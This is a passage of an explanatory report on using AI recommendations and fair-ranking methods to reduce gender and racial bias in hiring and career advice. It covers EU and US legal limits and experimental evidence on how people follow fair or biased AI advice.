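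Only a fifth of the tool's recommendations were wrong, but 13 of the 19 extra acceptances were. The manager had already accepted most of the good recommendations, so the ones left for the nudge to win over were mostly bad. In general:

change in correct decisions = extra good recommendations accepted − extra bad recommendations accepted

Here that is 6 − 13 = −7. Whether a nudge will help therefore depends on the quality of the recommendations people currently refuse, rather than the average quality of all the tool's recommendations.

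The same nudge could greatly improve a prejudiced manager's decisions. If she accepted only 40 of the capable applicants and 5 of the unsuitable ones without the nudge, but 70 and 12 with it, her correct decisions would rise from 55 to 78. The acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell these two managers apart.

Reviewers are also there to catch unexpected faults, including faulty corrections. A reviewer who has learned to agree with the AI will let biased advice through too. An advised user often has no further check, so the four unsuited women in the earlier example would avoid bad advice only if they doubted it themselves.

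### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act prohibits some forms of steering outright. Under Article 5(1)(a), as the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain, a practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
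- The techniques aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Moving engineering from ninth place to second on a visible list should fall well outside this ban, since the student can still read and choose every option. The non-binding guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion from it, which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) summarises as persuasion that is transparent and respects individual autonomy.

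Other designs come closer to being illegal. The guidelines list misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people miss the rest, as an example of a subliminal technique. They also mention persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. An invented statistic about how many women choose engineering would be deceptive. These designs are illegal only if they also meet the conditions on impaired decisions and significant harm, but an expensive and unsuitable degree could plausibly count as financial harm.

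The ban has no exception for good causes. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, specifically mentions nudging people in ways that subvert their autonomy, and it makes clear that the ban can apply even if the provider intends no harm.

Tools for school pupils need particular care. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For the prohibition to apply, there must also be distorted behaviour and significant harm, but informed decision-making need not be appreciably impaired. Under the guidelines, ordinary systems that support children's learning are not affected.

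Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for enforcing them apply from 2 August 2026, according to a 2026 European Commission report. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A system that falls outside the bans must still comply with the EU's anti-discrimination, data protection and consumer laws.

### EU rules on human oversight

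A nudge aimed at hiring managers must also comply with the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which cover the uses listed in its Annex III, including recruiting and selecting job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to disregard, override or reverse that output.

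Article 14 does not prohibit nudges or limit how often a manager may agree with the system. But a design would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 if it hid the override button, or if it required a long justification for rejecting a recommendation but none for accepting it.

These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The duties apply to systems already on the market by then only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

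The amendment also changed two rules that matter for debiasing. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee a particular level of understanding. A new Article 4a allows them to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. EU data protection law does not class gender as sensitive data, so correcting gender bias does not depend on this exception, although the ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

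### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms, which publish information that their users supply. A job board that carries employers' advertisements would normally count as one, while a university's own career adviser would not. The provisions below exempt small companies.

Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Such interfaces are known as dark patterns, though Leiser (2024) notes that people also use the term loosely for any annoying design. In the narrower sense, dark patterns are coercive and manipulative, and often benefit the provider at the user's expense. Article 25 concerns the effect on users' decisions, so a fairness nudge can breach it even if the provider gains nothing. The article does not apply to practices already covered by EU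 consumer or data protection law.

Fabbri's *From Digital Nudging to Users' Self-Determination* explains that Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A fairness correction that substantially changes the ranking would probably be one of these criteria, so a platform should not apply it in secret. Fabbri points out that Article 27 does not require platforms to let users change the parameters. If a platform does offer such options, users must be able to reach them directly from the part of the interface that shows the ranked information.

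### US limits on correcting hiring decisions

In the United States, the method used to correct bias can be illegal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991 it has also prohibited them from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on any of these grounds. An employer that set a lower cut-off for women to reach demographic parity would therefore run a serious legal risk.

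Good intentions do not remove that risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. To discard them lawfully, the city would have needed a strong basis in evidence for believing that using the results would make it liable for discrimination.

Leaving a biased tool alone can also be illegal. Title VII prohibits selection practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group (known as disparate impact), unless the employer shows that they are job-related and necessary for the business. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it did not change the statute.

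Employers therefore have the most freedom to act before they score anyone, for example by removing a criterion that excludes women and is unrelated to the job. The gender projection in the career study falls between such changes and separate cut-offs. Its designers used gender to build the correction, but the system applies one formula to everybody and does not need to know an individual's gender. That makes it easier to defend than separate cut-offs, but it may still be unlawful in hiring.

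### Checklist before choosing a technique

- **Fit:** Check that the recommendations people now refuse would actually suit them, or would lead to correct decisions about others.
- **Fairness measure:** Write down which measure the correction serves, why the groups' rates differ, and who approved the choice.
- **Cost:** Estimate what a wrong acceptance costs and who pays. Start with choices that people can easily reverse.
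- **Freedom to refuse:** Keep every option visible, make refusing as easy as accepting, and tell users about the correction.
- **Human review:** Count wrong acceptances and wrong refusals separately, and stop the nudge if correct decisions fall.
- **EU law:** Check the technique against Article 5 of the AI Act, especially if children will use the system. Platforms must also meet the Digital Services Act's rules, and hiring tools should be ready for the oversight duties by 2 December 2027.
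- **US law:** Get legal advice before using a protected attribute to change any applicant's score, rank or cut-off.

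## Choosing the order and make-up of the list

The order of a list influences choices even without any message. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) estimated this effect in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* by having 1,079 people act as employers and choose from lists of ten workers. When two workers had the same gender, experience, reviews and reliability, the one ranked about three places lower had roughly half the odds of being an employer's first choice and about a fifth lower odds of being in the employer's top four. Participants had some reason to trust the order, because the researchers had told them it came from an algorithm with access to each worker's full résumé.

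### Re-ranking ten workers with Det-Greedy

Fair ranking uses the effect of position to help an under-represented group. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe Det-Greedy, the algorithm that LinkedIn adopted for recruiters' searches. It needs a score for every candidate, which an existing model supplies, and a target share *p* for every group. Among the first *k* places, a group should have at least *p* × *k* members rounded down, and at most *p* × *k* rounded up. The algorithm fills the list from the top and applies two rules at each place:

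1. If a group is below its minimum, place that group's best remaining candidate. If several groups are, take the highest scorer among them.
2. Otherwise, place the best remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

For example, one of Sühr and colleagues' lists comes from TaskRabbit, a site where customers hire people for odd jobs. It has seven men and three women, and TaskRabbit ranked the women fourth, seventh and tenth. The target is 42% women, their share of workers on the site.

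| Place | Minimum number of women | Women placed so far | Best remaining man | Best remaining woman | Next on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8686 | 0.8485 | Man |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8590 | 0.8485 | Man |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.8502 | 0.8485 | Woman |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8502 | 0.8395 | Man |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.8481 | 0.8395 | Woman |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.8481 | 0.8339 | Man |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.8467 | 0.8339 | Man |
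| 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.8384 | 0.8339 | Woman |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.8384 | – | Man |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.8372 | – | Man |

The women move up to third, fifth and eighth. At tenth place the minimum rises to four, but no women are left, so the last man takes that place. The loss in predicted quality is small. The woman in third place has a score of 0.8485, and the man she moves ahead of has 0.8502.

Sühr and colleagues report a different fair order, with the women second, fourth and sixth. Rounding the minimum to the nearest whole number instead of down would produce that order. Their participants therefore saw a stronger correction than LinkedIn's published rules would give, and the results below may overstate what those rules achieve.

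The target share determines which fairness measure the ranking meets. LinkedIn sets the target to the gender mix of the candidates who match a recruiter's search, which comes close to equal opportunity if everyone who matches is qualified. Setting it to the gender mix of all candidates would give demographic parity.

Det-Greedy always meets its minimums with two or three groups, as long as each group has enough candidates. With four or more groups, such as combinations of gender and age, it can miss a minimum. For such cases, Geyik and colleagues offer DetConstSort, a variant that plans several places ahead and always meets the minimums.

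### How 1,079 stand-in employers chose

Sühr and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to act as employers. Each participant picked four workers, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to TaskRabbit's order, a random order or the fair order. About half of the participants saw the same lists with the genders swapped, so that three men competed with seven women.

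The three lists differed in how the women compared with the men:

- **Experienced men:** The men had mostly completed far more tasks than the women.
- **Competitive women:** Few workers had much experience, and the one with the most was a woman.
- **Newcomers:** Nobody had completed more than two tasks. The women had completed none and held the last three places.

Every participant saw all three lists, each paired at random with one of the jobs. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the three under-represented workers. They made up 30% of each list, so choosing at random would give them 30% of the choices.

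| Under-represented group and job | First choice: TaskRabbit order | First choice: random order | First choice: fair order | All four: TaskRabbit order | All four: random order | All four: fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, moving | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Women, event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Women, shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |
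| Men, moving | 17.3 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 29.6 | 30.9 |
| Men, event staffing | 15.2 | 20.8 | 22.1 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 27.6 |
| Men, shopping | 16.1 | 24.3 | 25.7 | 25.6 | 28.6 | 28.7 |

Fair ranking raised women's share of first choices in every job, by 7 to 17 percentage points. Their share of all four choices rose by only 3 to 5 points. Fair ranking mostly moved women up among the workers an employer would have picked anyway, which matters much more if the employer hires one person than if they hire four.

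A random order achieved much of the same effect, accounting for about two thirds of the gain in first choices for moving jobs. Shuffling candidates whose scores are almost tied may therefore be a useful alternative, and it is easier to defend legally because it doesn't use anyone's gender. However, the researchers had searched for lists with most of the women in the bottom half, so both the random and the fair order could help more than they usually would.

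### Where profiles and preferences limited the effect

Fair ranking helped most on the newcomers' list, where the women looked much like the men but ranked below them. The women's share of all four choices for moving jobs rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. On the list with experienced men, it rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%, because employers could see that the men had done more work. On the list with competitive women, employers hiring for events already gave women 49.2% of their choices under TaskRabbit's order, and the fair order did not increase that share (46.9%).

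Moving assistance was the job for which employers persistently preferred men. They were less likely to choose a woman for it than for event staffing, even after the researchers accounted for position and qualifications. Sühr and colleagues conclude that such a preference reduces the effect of fair ranking. In their averages, though, women gained at least as much in moving as in the other two jobs. They started from a lower share in moving, so even with the fair order they received 28.5% of the choices, the same share they received for shopping without any correction.

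The dampening is easier to see on the list with experienced men if we compare women with men who had identical profiles and positions. When women were the minority, the fair order raised their share of the moving choices by about 2 percentage points. When men were the minority, it raised men's share by 8 points, from 15.3% to 23.3%. Each figure is based on about 60 participants, so chance could explain the difference.

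The study measured stated preferences, because no worker was actually hired. The researchers promised a 15-cent bonus to anyone whose recommended worker was hired, but paid it to everyone.

### Employers who compensated across jobs

Sühr and colleagues also asked participants how they had decided, and read a random sample of 100 of the longer answers. About 12% of these participants said they had deliberately balanced men and women. Another 35% wanted to treat similar workers alike, whatever their gender. Some picked from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced workers a chance, and some knowingly discriminated against a group in one job and made up for it in another.

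Judging a fair ranking only by its totals can miss an employer's habit of choosing workers by gender for particular jobs. If an employer picks only men for moving and mostly women for shopping, the overall numbers may look balanced even though women get no moving jobs. A test should therefore report results for each type of job separately and follow each employer from one job to the next.

Compensation could also make a correction seem weaker than it is. An employer who already wants to pick two women out of four will do so under either order. The fair order can then change which women the employer picks, but not how many.

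### LinkedIn's live test

LinkedIn had tried Det-Greedy on real recruiters before Sühr and colleagues ran their study. The test ran for three weeks in 2018 on several hundred thousand users of LinkedIn Recruiter, the company's search tool for employers. A random half saw the fair order, and the rest saw the usual one.

| Measure | Usual order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum for each gender | 33% | 95% |
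| Average skew of the less favoured gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | – | Within 1% of the usual order |
| Messages that candidates answered positively | – | Within 1% of the usual order |

Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's actual share divided by its target share. A skew of −0.259 means that the less favoured gender had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. Neither change in messages was statistically significant. LinkedIn later used the fair order for all Recruiter users worldwide.

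Fair results did not drive customers away in the test, at least over three weeks, and a business would want to know that first. But Geyik and colleagues report only total messages, which would stay the same whether recruiters wrote to more women and fewer men or scrolled past the women and wrote to the same men as before. The test also did not measure who got hired.

### Balanced lists of equally good candidates

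Changing the make-up of a list can work even if its order is random. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked more than 4,900 people to recommend four of eight fictional candidates to a friend. The lists covered 14 occupations, and each was 25%, 50% or 75% women. The researchers randomly assigned male and female names and pronouns to the profiles, so the women were on average as qualified as the men.

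With balanced lists, the number of women chosen did not differ significantly from chance in ten of the 14 occupations. These included plumbing and orthopaedic surgery, where women make up only 3.5% and 5.3% of the workforce. The exceptions were obstetrician-gynaecologists (60% of choices went to women), nannies (58%), urologists (47%) and dermatologists (45%). If gender played no part, about 1.4% of participants would pick four women from a balanced list. For obstetrician-gynaecologists, 16% did, and many explained that their friend would prefer a female doctor. Participants still preferred women as obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies when the lists had 75% or 25% women.

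Peng and colleagues describe balancing the list as a way to correct bias, but in seven of the ten occupations participants had no measurable bias to correct. They chose women roughly in proportion to the share of women on the list, including when that share was 25% or 75%. In some other occupations, male and female participants had opposite preferences that cancelled out in the total, so a manager hiring alone might still be biased even though the average participant was not.

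If a preference persists whatever the list looks like, an employer will need something else, such as the training that a later section covers.

### Why a balanced shortlist can leave hiring unchanged

Real shortlists rarely contain equally strong men and women. When most applicants are men, shortlisting equal numbers means going further down the ranking of women than of men. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that this can cancel the effect of a balanced shortlist even if the manager has no gender bias.

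Suppose 80 men and 20 women of equal ability apply for one job, and an algorithm shortlists the five best of each. The shortlist then includes the top quarter of the women but only the top sixteenth of the men, so the shortlisted men will usually have higher scores from the algorithm.

If the manager scores people exactly as the algorithm does, she hires the highest scorer of all 100 applicants, who is always on the shortlist because it includes the best man and the best woman. Women are 20% of the applicants and as able as the men, so she hires a woman 20% of the time. She would have hired the same person without the balanced shortlist. The same holds if she hires up to five people, because the best five applicants are always on the shortlist.

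If the manager's judgment is unrelated to the algorithm's, the women's lower scores don't affect her choice. Each of the ten candidates is equally likely to be her favourite, so she hires a woman 50% of the time.

Real managers fall in between. Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated where they fall, using 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. They trained one model to predict which applicants screeners let through, and another to predict which ones hiring managers then advanced. The correlation between the two models' scores averaged 0.43. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because a résumé shows technical skills more clearly.

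The researchers then estimated what balanced shortlists would do in jobs where women were the minority of applicants:

| | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women after the manager's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical jobs | 23% | 50% | 36% |

The estimated increase from 31% to 41% is sizable, at about a third, but it is only about half the gain one might expect from the shortlist. It also depends on managers judging women as they did before, and Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn that a known diversity rule could create a stigma against the women it helps.

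An unbiased manager who receives a half-female shortlist would hire women 41% of the time, which may look like prejudice. An auditor should therefore compare the scores of the men and women on the shortlist before blaming the manager.

A similar disappointment can discourage recruiters. *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes how Facebook gave its recruiters extra points for diverse hires. The managers who made the final decisions had no such incentive and turned down many of the diverse candidates, and many recruiters went back to their usual methods.

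The balanced shortlist also carries a legal risk in the United States. Parasurama and Ipeirotis distinguish it from an illegal hiring quota because the manager can still choose anyone. But the algorithm reaches equal numbers by setting a lower cut-off for women, which may violate the ban on separate cut-offs described in the previous section.

### Shortlists that complement the manager

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a shortlist that still has equal numbers of men and women but also accounts for the manager's likely judgment. One model predicts how good each applicant is, and another predicts how the manager will rate them. The method then selects strong applicants while keeping the manager's expected ratings of the men and the women as close together as possible.

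Suppose two women compete for the last place on a shortlist, and the manager would give the men on it an average rating of 80. The first woman has a predicted quality of 84 but an expected rating of 60 from the manager. The second has a predicted quality of 82 and an expected rating of 78. An ordinary balanced shortlist would include the first woman, whom the manager will probably reject. The complementary shortlist would include the second, whose predicted quality is two points lower but who has a real chance of being hired.

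The researchers also recommend screening candidates using different criteria from the manager's. If two algorithms predict job performance equally well, a company should choose the one that agrees less with its managers. This makes the balanced shortlist more effective. It should also improve the hires, because two partly independent opinions contain more information than the same opinion twice. Training the algorithm on managers' past decisions instead makes it agree with them more.

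Of seven screening methods compared, the complementary shortlist led to the highest share of women among hires, with little loss of expected quality. Matching the shortlist to the share of women among applicants, as demographic parity requires, slightly reduced the number of women hired, because the existing process already favoured women at that stage.

All of these gains come from simulations in which the researchers' own model of managers' decisions stood in for real managers. The complementary shortlist used the same model's scores, so it relied on perfect information about how each simulated manager would choose. Real managers are much harder to predict. Given one applicant whom a manager advanced and one whom the manager rejected, the model ranked the advanced applicant higher only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also had no data on job performance,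 so they generated the quality scores artificially.

Evidence from real hires supports part of the idea. In *Who Shortlists?*, Sarabi and Lehmann studied a multinational company that moved shortlisting from hiring managers to human resources departments at different times in different places. They compared changes in places that had switched with changes in places that had not yet switched, and found that the switch increased the share of women among new hires. A second opinion may have helped, as the model predicts, but human resources staff may also have been less biased than the managers.

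Two simpler changes to a shortlist may also help, and neither requires an algorithm or different standards for different candidates. In *Research: To Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring, Make Your Shortlist Longer* (2021), Lucas, Giurge and colleagues asked participants to name candidates for a role. *The Psychologist* magazine reports that people who listed six names included a higher proportion of women than people who listed three, and were more likely to pick a woman as their top candidate. *Research: A Method for Overcoming Implicit Bias When Considering Job Candidates* (2020) reports that dividing candidates into categories led reviewers to select a more diverse group without lowering its quality.

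### Film lists matched to each user's tastes

For advised users, a designer can set the make-up of a list by each person's own tastes, a method known as calibration. If 30% of the films a user has rated are little known, then about 30% of her recommendations should be as well. In simplified form, the system looks for the list with the best value of:

(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × mismatch with the user's own mix

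At λ = 0, only relevance counts, and at λ = 1, only the match does.

*User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations* (Alves, Jannach and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 500 people, most of them young women from a Brazilian book-review site. Participants rated at least seven films, received ten recommendations and picked one to watch later. The researchers calibrated some lists by popularity and others by production budget, with λ = 0.5, which replaced about two of the ten films.

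The added films made up about 21% of the calibrated lists and received about 20% of the choices, so participants seem to have found them as appealing as the films the recommender ranked highest for them. Ratings of the system's quality did not differ significantly between calibrated and uncalibrated lists. Unlike the stand-in employers, participants did not favour the top of the list, possibly because they could judge the films for themselves.

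The study did not check whether anyone watched the films, and a related nudge toward unfamiliar books did lower satisfaction, as the section on trust describes. Calibration also aims only to match users' existing tastes, so if nearly all users prefer blockbusters, a calibrated system will keep recommending them and small producers will gain little. When the researchers calibrated by budget, most of the added films people chose were medium- or high-budget.

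Some participants saw an uncalibrated list with a short note on the page saying it might include lesser-known and lower-budget films. They rated the recommendations as fairer (6.12 out of 7) than did participants who saw an uncalibrated list without the note (5.54). High fairness ratings therefore don't prove that a list is fair.

An earlier calibration method had replaced two films in ten in tests on old data, but in the pilot study, with 365 real users, it replaced fewer than one in ten. The researchers had to change the method and retune it on the pilot users' ratings. Before measuring acceptance, a designer should therefore count how many recommendations the correction changes for real users.

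### Fair results as the default

A default is what people get if they do nothing. When LinkedIn extended its fair order to every Recruiter user, recruiters got it without asking. A designer could add a switch that restores the old order, which would make the correction visible and easy to refuse. LinkedIn's test assigned each recruiter to one order or the other, so it doesn't show how many would have used such a switch.

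The effect of a switch depends on who uses it. In the TaskRabbit study, fair ranking raised women's share of first choices for moving jobs from about 10% to 28%. If 30% of employers switched back to the old order and gave women 10% again, the overall share would be:

0.7 × 28% + 0.3 × 10% = 22.6%

The benefit of starting users with the fair order would be even lower if the employers most opposed to hiring women were the ones who turned it off. Comparing employers who kept the fair order with those who turned it off would also exaggerate the benefit, since the two groups probably differed from the start. A sound test would randomly assign users to start with either the fair order or the old one, let both groups switch, and compare everyone in the two groups, including those who switched.

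## Showing fair advice to people who decide about others

A shortlist determines whom a hiring manager considers, but the manager still judges each person on it. The simplest way to influence that judgment is to show a fair score or recommendation next to each application, with no argument for following it.

### AI scores in a real search for a web developer

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) tested this in recruitment for a real job in the United States. A commercial AI tool read applicants' written answers to five interview questions and gave each applicant a score out of 100. Men averaged 30 and women 32, not a significant difference.

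The researchers then paid 507 people in the American technology industry $20 each to rate four applicants, two men and two women, from 0 to 100. Most (84%) had hiring experience from their own jobs. They all read each applicant's interview answers and a short profile, but the researchers randomly varied whether they also saw the applicant's first name and AI score.

| What evaluators saw | Evaluators | Gap between men's and women's average ratings |
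|---|---|---|
| Name, no AI score | 202 | 2.90 points (p = 0.03) |
| Name and AI score | 145 | 1.07 points (p = 0.61) |
| Neither | 156 | 0.18 points (p = 0.92) |

Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI scores removed the gender gap, but the evidence for average ratings is weaker. The gap was significant when evaluators did not see the scores and not significant when they did, but the difference between these two gaps was not itself significant (p = 0.22). Ratings also varied more when evaluators saw the scores, which made any remaining gap harder to detect. The effect was clearer near the top of the ratings, where employers choose their shortlists. At the 90th percentile, the gap shifted by 6.6 points in women's favour (p = 0.02).

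Hiding names did significantly reduce the average gap, and an employer can do that without AI. But it stops working once the employer meets the applicants, whereas a score can stay in view until the final decision.

The AI scores made the most difference among the roughly 40% of evaluators who held the stereotype that men are generally better at web development. These evaluators rated women 5.6 points lower than men without the scores and 0.6 points lower with them. The other evaluators showed no significant gap with or without the scores. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated, but it is the best evidence in this section that fair advice can correct a biased judgment.

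Only 8% of evaluators' ratings were within five points of the AI score. Evaluators were six percentage points more likely to rate a woman below her AI score than a man below his (p = 0.02), so some of the bias remained in how they departed from the advice.

These ratings had consequences for the applicants. The researchers told evaluators that their answers would help decide who advanced, used the ratings and AI scores to draw up a shortlist, and made offers to several people. But the evaluators were not choosing their own colleagues, and they were paid $20 regardless of how well they judged. A manager who has to work with the new employee might trust the AI score less.

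Avery and colleagues also report that AI raised women's share of applicants at the 90th percentile by 160%. An employer that only adds scores to its review process is unlikely to see as large an increase, because the figure includes the effect of a separate experiment on applicants. In that experiment, telling applicants that AI rather than a hiring team would assess them raised the share of women who completed the application from 52% to about 69% and lowered the share of men who did so from 60% to about 48%.

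Whether managers should follow such a score depends on how good it is. In Avery, Ip and colleagues' *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately assessed 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The share of women was over ten percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of applicants' employment a year later. The recruiters didn't see the AI's scores, so the experiment supports the quality of the advice but doesn't show whether anyone would follow it. Employers also can't assume that every tool is this fair. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* reports significant adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants in a large set of real hiring recommendations.

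### Following biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) examined how biased advice affects hiring decisions. The analysis covered 528 participants recruited online and 1,526 hiring scenarios across 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five fictional men to interview. Four were qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified man therefore had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

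The first scenario came without AI advice. The next three came with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked such résumés. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI recommendations | Estimated chance of choosing more White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
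| Neutral: one candidate from each group | 49% |
| Moderately favouring White candidates | 75% |
| Both White candidates and nobody else | 90% |
| Moderately favouring the other group | 25% |
| Both candidates from the other group and nobody else | 9% |

The widely quoted 90% figure therefore applies to the most extreme bias in high-status jobs. The recommendations influenced even participants who thought they were poor, and many who called them unimportant.

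The experiment made the AI's advice easy to follow. All four serious candidates were about equally qualified, so participants gave up nothing by letting the AI choose among them. Each participant also saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, and a single pair of White candidates does not prove bias. The results therefore do not show that people would follow an AI in rejecting a much stronger candidate, but they do show that reviewers who check one vacancy at a time will have difficulty noticing a bias that appears only across many vacancies.

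Wilson and colleagues also tested whether an implicit-association test could serve as a safeguard. In this five-minute test, people sort words and pictures quickly, and researchers infer from their reaction times how strongly they associate, for example, White people with high status. Half of the participants took the test before choosing candidates, and the other half took it afterwards. Those who took it first appeared more willing to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black candidates was 13.0% higher and for Hispanic candidates 12.7% higher.

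The order of the tasks significantly changed how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices. Someone who has just sorted words by race may also guess what the researchers are studying and answer accordingly. The analysis showed no sign that the test helped people resist biased advice in particular. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) raises the possibility of using such tests in hiring training, but an employer should first try this on a random half of its managers.

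### Does neutral advice correct as strongly as biased advice misleads?

Neutral advice made no significant difference in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, but the experiment could hardly have detected a correction of bias because participants' unaided choices were already balanced on average. The neutral advice also named one candidate from each group, so participants who followed it fully still had to choose which group got the third place.

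*Contaminated Collaboration*, whose language model with a neutral prompt gave men and women the same share of stereotypically male jobs, also includes a writing experiment from June 2026 that comes closer to the question. In it, 123 university students each wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate whose gender the researchers randomly varied. Some students wrote alone, and the others consulted a model with either a neutral prompt or one that steered it toward gender stereotypes. A plan counted as stereotyped if people of the graduate's gender hold more than 60% of US jobs in the recommended occupation.

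| | Stereotyped plans by students | Stereotyped plans by the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 71.4% (30 of 42) | 74.0% |
| No AI | 45.0% (18 of 40) | – |
| Neutral model | 39.0% (16 of 41) | 35.1% |

The biased model raised the share of stereotyped plans by 26 percentage points (p = 0.024). The neutral model lowered it by only 6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.656). None of the students who used the biased model reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions.

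It would be a mistake to conclude from this that people resist fair advice. The biased model was much further from what students wrote unaided, so it had more room to move them. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, use a measure of influence that takes this into account:

influence = (result with advice − result without advice) / (the advice − result without advice)

An influence of 0 means that people ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Applying the same idea to the shares in the table gives:

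- Biased model: (71.4 − 45.0) / (74.0 − 45.0) = 0.91
- Neutral model: (39.0 − 45.0) / (35.1 − 45.0) = 0.61

On this measure, the difference between the two models is much smaller than the gap between 26 points and 6. With about 40 students per group, the models may not differ. A rough 95% confidence interval for the neutral model's effect, calculated from the counts above, runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 15.

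Wilson and colleagues' results also suggest that the direction of advice matters less than its distance from what people would have chosen without it. In high-status jobs, recommending only White candidates moved choices by 41 percentage points, and recommending only candidates from the other group moved them by 40 points in the opposite direction. If managers move 60% of the way toward the advice in either direction, a fair score cuts a biased manager's ten-point gap between men and women to four points, while a biased score with a ten-point gap gives an unbiased manager a six-point gap.

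Some evidence suggests that AI suggestions do not always reduce bias. *Contaminated Collaboration* cites a 2026 experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which people writing stories with predictive text kept to stereotypes even when the model suggested single words that contradicted them. A suggested word is easy to ignore, and a story writer has a whole plot in mind, so the result may not apply to a score shown beside a job application. But designers cannot assume that fair advice will have the same influence in every task.

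Students who used the neutral model recommended stereotypically male occupations for 60% of the women and 62% of the men, much as the model did on its own.

### Unequal responses to the same score

So far the calculation has assumed that a score influences judgments about every group equally. Green and Chen tested that assumption with the kind of risk score that some American courts use when deciding which criminal defendants to release before trial. They asked 554 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate how likely 25 real defendants were to commit a crime or miss their court date if released. Participants saw each defendant's race, age, alleged offence and criminal record, and a randomly chosen group also saw a score from an algorithm that did not use race. The researchers knew what each defendant had done after release and paid participants more for accurate estimates.

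The score's average influence was 0.61. It lowered estimates about Black and White defendants to the same extent, but when it was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants (p = 0.02). In practice this difference was small. The score raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.076).

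Participants also estimated a higher risk than the score more often for Black defendants (30% of the time) than for White defendants (22%). Green and Chen traced this difference to other facts in the profiles, such as earlier arrests, rather than to race directly. The algorithm had already counted those arrests, so participants who raised their estimates because of them were counting them twice. A hiring manager could likewise double-count a gap in an applicant's career. If women on the shortlist have more such gaps, the manager will mark them down more often, even without considering gender.

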